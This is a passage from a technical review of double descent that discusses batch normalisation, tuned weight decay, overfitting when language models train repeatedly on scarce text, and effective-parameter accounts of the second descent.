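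Yang and Suzuki suggest, without testing it, that batch normalisation might reduce double descent because it is similar to dropout in some ways and is likely to speed up convergence. Faster convergence raised the peak in Liu and Flanigan's experiments, so it is a doubtful reason to expect a lower one. The five-layer networks that Yang and Suzuki used to study dropout had batch normalisation after each of their four convolutional layers, and they still showed double descent when trained without dropout.

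Gamba and colleagues used the same network designs as Nakkiran and colleagues, but without batch normalisation. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of the five-layer networks peaked in both studies, so batch normalisation is neither necessary for the peak nor enough to remove it. The two studies used different step sizes and lengths of training, so we cannot tell from them whether batch normalisation changes the height or position of the peak.

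Batch normalisation also changes what weight decay does. Doubling all the weights that feed into a normalised unit doubles the mean and standard deviation of its outputs before normalisation, so the normalised values stay the same. A penalty on those weights therefore does not limit what the unit can compute, although it still affects how quickly the weights change direction during training. Tuned weight decay largely removed the peak on CIFAR-100 in networks of this five-layer design. If those networks also had batch normalisation, the penalty presumably worked by limiting the weights that do not feed into normalised units or by changing how training proceeded, and the formula with 1/(curvature + λ) would not fully explain the result.

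A direct test would be to train networks with and without batch normalisation at many widths on the same noisy labels, with no other regulariser. They would have to be compared at equal training loss as well as after equal numbers of steps, because after equal numbers of steps the networks without normalisation might have no peak only because they had not yet fitted the data. A lower peak in the normalised networks at equal training loss would be evidence that batch normalisation leads to better solutions as well as faster training.

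## Why large models in ordinary training rarely show the peak

Developers often train a series of increasingly large models to predict how much a further increase in size would help. In these scaling studies, test loss generally falls smoothly with size. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite two influential studies of language models and one of vision transformers (Transformers that classify images) that show no peak. They count double descent among the "edge cases" of deep learning, which challenge intuition but seldom matter in practice.

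### Regularisation or fresh data

Jeffares and van der Schaar tentatively suggest that ordinary training already includes enough regularisation to prevent the peak, some of it explicit and some from early stopping and stochastic gradient descent. However, part of the theory they cite concerns penalties tuned for each model size. Language-model developers seldom tune so carefully. They often copy a weight decay of 0.1 from existing recipes (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-training under infinite compute*).

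A rival explanation, which doesn't depend on regularisation, is that training never reaches the interpolation threshold. Language models usually train on most of their text only once. In a single pass, the loss on each batch is computed before the model has trained on it, so it also measures test loss. The tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text also far outnumber the model's parameters. A standard rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, and some developers use 2,000 to get a good small model.

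The two explanations lead to different predictions for models trained on the same text many times. If ordinary regularisation prevents the peak, test loss should keep falling as models get larger, but if fresh data prevents it, test loss should start to rise with size unless the regularisation is stronger.

### Repeated training on a small body of text

Kim and colleagues effectively ran this test, because computing power for training is growing much faster than the supply of web text. They trained networks of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 million tokens. The largest had seven parameters per token, 140 times the ratio implied by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

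They first kept weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the step size and the number of passes for each network. Choosing the number of passes works much like early stopping, and the optimiser was a variant of stochastic gradient descent, so this setup included everything that Jeffares and van der Schaar list. Test loss still rose between 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. When every network made four passes, training loss fell with size while test loss rose, which suggests overfitting. The 1.4-billion network also had only 16 layers, compared with 24 in the 600-million one, and this may account for some of the rise.

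Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay as well. For each size, they changed one setting at a time until no single change improved the result. The table lists the settings they found.

| Parameters | Weight decay | Passes through the text | Peak step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

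With these settings, loss fell at every increase in size. It closely followed a curve that approaches 3.43 as the network becomes infinitely large, whereas the lowest loss across all sizes with weight decay of 0.1 was about 3.75. Loss also fell with every increase in parameter count for training sets of 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

At every step, the optimiser shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the step size times the weight decay. At the peak step size, this is 0.24% for the smallest network and 0.32% for the largest, so the penalty grew less with network size than the weight decay did. The difference from ordinary practice is much larger. For the 300-million-parameter network, the shrinkage was 0.48% per step, compared with 0.01% in the best run with a weight decay of 0.1.

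The tuning had to be repeated at each size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest network's weight decay of 0.8 for all four networks, the curve was no longer monotone. When they kept its 16 passes and retuned the rest, the loss levelled off much sooner. They connect their result with the theory of optimally tuned ridge regression. The result closely resembles the CIFAR-100 experiment with tuned weight decay, but it is less clear evidence that the penalty removes the peak, because the CIFAR-100 networks trained for a million steps, while these trained for at most 16 passes and probably did not fit the training data exactly.

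The results suggest that single-pass language models show no peak mainly because they train on fresh data. When text was repeated, ordinary regularisation did not prevent test error from rising, but much stronger regularisation did. Training models of many sizes for a single pass without weight decay would test this more cleanly.

Averaging the outputs of several models reduced the loss even more than enlarging one model. Three 300-million-parameter networks averaged together had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large network. Large groups worked best when each network was trained with twice the passes over the data and half the weight decay that were best for a single network, so each one overfitted more. This would be expected if variance causes much of the error, because averaging reduces variance. Kim and colleagues favour another explanation, that separately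 trained networks learn different useful features.

### Later studies of repeated text

Three studies from 2026 confirm that larger models overfit repeated text more. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They started from a standard formula for the loss that treats every token as new, and added a term for overfitting:

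P·R·N/U

Here N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and P a constant estimated from the data. For eight passes over 200 million tokens, the term is about 5P with 150 million parameters and 49P with 1.4 billion. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. The term never falls as N grows, yet even this simple version fitted the results much better than earlier formulas. A second descent therefore seems to have had little effect in the range tested.

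Lovelace and colleagues also found that a larger model trained for fewer passes over the data can beat a smaller one trained for more. At one computing budget, with 500 million distinct tokens, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes did clearly better than one with 700 million parameters trained for ten. Reducing the number of passes limits overfitting in the same way as early stopping.

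Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 100 million tokens in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Tuned weight decay lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 at 257 million parameters, and the tuned loss at 1.4 billion parameters was about 3.35. They then added a second training loss on copies of the text with random tokens masked, which resembles dropout applied to the inputs. This improved the result at every size, by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest. Masking therefore does not simply duplicate weight decay, although the extra gain was small.

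The third study, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), used the same training recipe throughout. It found that a second pass over the data was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of fresh text, but each further pass was worth less. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. With half a billion distinct tokens, the study's fitted formula puts the lowest loss at only 164 million parameters. Kim and colleagues had less text, but their results still improved with every increase in model size up to 1.4 billion parameters, presumably because they retuned the regularisation.

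*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls retuning weight decay at every model size "the standard mitigation" for overfitting on repeated data. It also tests running the same layers several times in a loop, which uses more computation without adding parameters. With weight decay fixed, adding loops matched the best loss from larger, carefully tuned models while using 2.2 times less computation. Retuning weight decay as well improved the loss by at most 0.02.

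Strong weight decay does not always help when text is scarce. Kim and colleagues also further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and found that repeating the text helped but weight decay did not.

### Peaks in language models

Some language models show full double descent, in which test loss rises and then falls a second time. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which a fixed share came from a small sample repeated many times. When repeats made up 90% of the tokens, test loss in several models fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, test loss had a long plateau instead of a rise.

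The damage was greatest when the loss on the repeated sample approached zero, as in other cases of double descent. A model can therefore reach something like the interpolation threshold on a small part of its data while training on the rest only once. In one example, only 10% of the tokens came from a sample repeated about 100 times, but a model with 800 million parameters did little better than one with 340 million trained in the same way.

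Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the repeated sample uses up capacity that the model needs for everything else. In their rough example, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 on ordinary text, and a model half the size has about 2.2. If memorising a tenth of the training tokens brings the loss on them to zero but leaves the larger model no better than the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98. That is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse on new text. Very small samples take little capacity to memorise, and large ones repeated only a few times are too hard to memorise, so the damage is greatest in between.

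They predict, by extrapolation, that as few as two repeats would significantly damage models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The prediction assumes 100 billion training tokens, and they expect less damage in practice because developers train such models on more tokens. Chai and Xiong found a second pass almost as good as fresh text, but they used far smaller models and repeated the whole training set, so their result does not show whether two repeats would damage the larger models.

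Scaling studies can also miss a peak because of how researchers analyse the runs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes models trained on 100 million tokens whose loss rose at 200 passes and then fell. The study's formula assumes that loss never rises with more passes, so the researchers left most of these runs out of the fit. A smooth fitted curve is therefore not evidence that there was no peak.

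Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, found that test loss rose with model width but did not clearly fall again. They trained small language models of many widths on about 300,000 tokens of Shakespeare, with the usual weight decay of 0.1. After about 21 passes through the data, test loss began to rise beyond a certain width, and after 50 passes it was still high in the widest models. Stopping each model at its best point removed the rise. They suggest that the pronounced second descent seen in image classifiers may not occur in models that generate text. However, they used a single, very small dataset, and the results of Hernandez and colleagues are evidence against this as a general rule.

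### Two ways of adding parameters

The smooth curves of scaling studies would be less surprising if the peak depended on how researchers add parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent*, by Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, argues that it does in three of the original examples that do not involve neural networks. In the simplest, the random forest, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single decision tree until it could grow no further. They then had to add parameters by adding trees and averaging their predictions. Test error began its second descent only after this switch.

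Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, the error followed a U-shaped curve or levelled off as they added leaves. With a fixed number of leaves per tree, adding trees never increased the error. They could move or remove the peak by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier. Boosting, which trains trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, gave the same pattern.

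In linear regression the switch is harder to see, because the researcher only adds features. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as combining all the features into n new ones, where n is the number of samples, and then fitting these by ordinary least squares. Beyond the threshold, extra features improve the n combinations but do not increase their number. If the researcher keeps fewer than n combinations from the start, the peak moves or disappears.

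Keeping fewer combinations regularises the model, because it discards the directions with the smallest singular values, which amplify noise the most. Limiting the number of leaves in a tree also regularises it, by stopping it from fitting every label. The argument is therefore compatible with the view that regularisers remove the peak.

### Counting effective parameters

To compare models that grow in different ways, Curth and colleagues count effective parameters. All the models they study predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. If s(x) is the list of weights for an input x, the effective number of parameters over m inputs is

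(n/m) Σ ‖s(x)‖²

where ‖s(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, a model that averages the labels of the five nearest training points gives each a weight of 1/5. The squares sum to 1/5, so with 100 samples the model has 20 effective parameters.

The number can differ between training inputs and new inputs. The table shows both values for linear regression with 100 samples and isotropic inputs, calculated from the exact formulas for Gaussian data.

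| Actual parameters | Effective, on training inputs | Effective, on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

Measured by effective number of parameters on new inputs, a model with 200 parameters is about as complex as one with 50, and a model with 1,000 is much simpler than either. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error from the original experiments against this number, the second descent folded back, leaving ordinary U-shaped curves.

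The effective number on new inputs also measures sensitivity to label noise. Label noise of variance σ² gives a prediction a variance of σ²‖s(x)‖², so the effective number must be high wherever the noise causes a large error. A ridge penalty lowers both the effective number and this variance, because it keeps the weights in s(x) small.

Their analysis also suggests why statisticians overlooked the second descent. Much of the older theory measured error on the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. A model that fits the training data exactly predicts the original labels at those inputs, so adding more parameters doesn't change its error.

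Curth and colleagues leave deep networks as an open question, and the peak there is harder to explain by a switch from gaining capacity to using it better. Nakkiran and colleagues widened their image classifiers in the same way on both sides of the threshold, with the same training procedure, and still found the peak. They also found it over training time, when the number of parameters is fixed. A deep network might still make this switch without anyone changing the procedure, as linear regression does, but nobody has shown this for deep networks in general.

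### Soft preferences for simple solutions

Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* explains the success of large models by soft inductive biases. A soft bias allows every solution but prefers simpler ones, whereas a hard bias rules some out, as when a researcher allows only straight lines. Wilson's main example is a high-order polynomial with an L2 penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits a straight line if the data allow one and uses higher powers only when the data require them. In his tests on three functions, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as an unpenalised polynomial of order 2 or 15, whatever the amount of data.

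Adding parameters can itself strengthen such a preference. Wilson argues that in larger networks, flat solutions make up a growing share of the parameter settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to find one. Flat solutions tend to be easier to compress, and a model that fits its training data and compresses well has a guaranteed upper limit on its test error. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

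Jeffares and van der Schaar list stochastic gradient descent among the regularisers that may prevent the peak, but Wilson considers its bias unnecessary for good generalisation. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as the stochastic version for large image classifiers.

A preference for simple solutions is present at every model size, but it does not help at the threshold. An implicit preference often only chooses between solutions that fit equally well, and least squares has only one exact fit at the threshold. A strong enough explicit penalty does help there, because it can also give up some of the fit for a simpler solution. Wilson's account of the second descent is about models with many exact fits to choose from, and he notes that language models often do not have more parameters than data. His account therefore does little to explain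 why single-pass training shows no peak.

Wilson measures simplicity by effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in which the training loss is strongly curved:

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

Here the λᵢ are the curvatures and α is a constant. In the paper's plots, this number rises up to the threshold and then falls, for both a ResNet-18 and a linear model. Curth and colleagues object that the number cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall beyond the threshold. They are right when α is fixed and the features are unscaled, since adding a feature then never lowers any non-zero curvature. The fall in Wilson's linear example presumably depends on some rescaling as the model grows. The objection does not directly apply to deep networks, because a wider network learns different features and its curvatures can fall.
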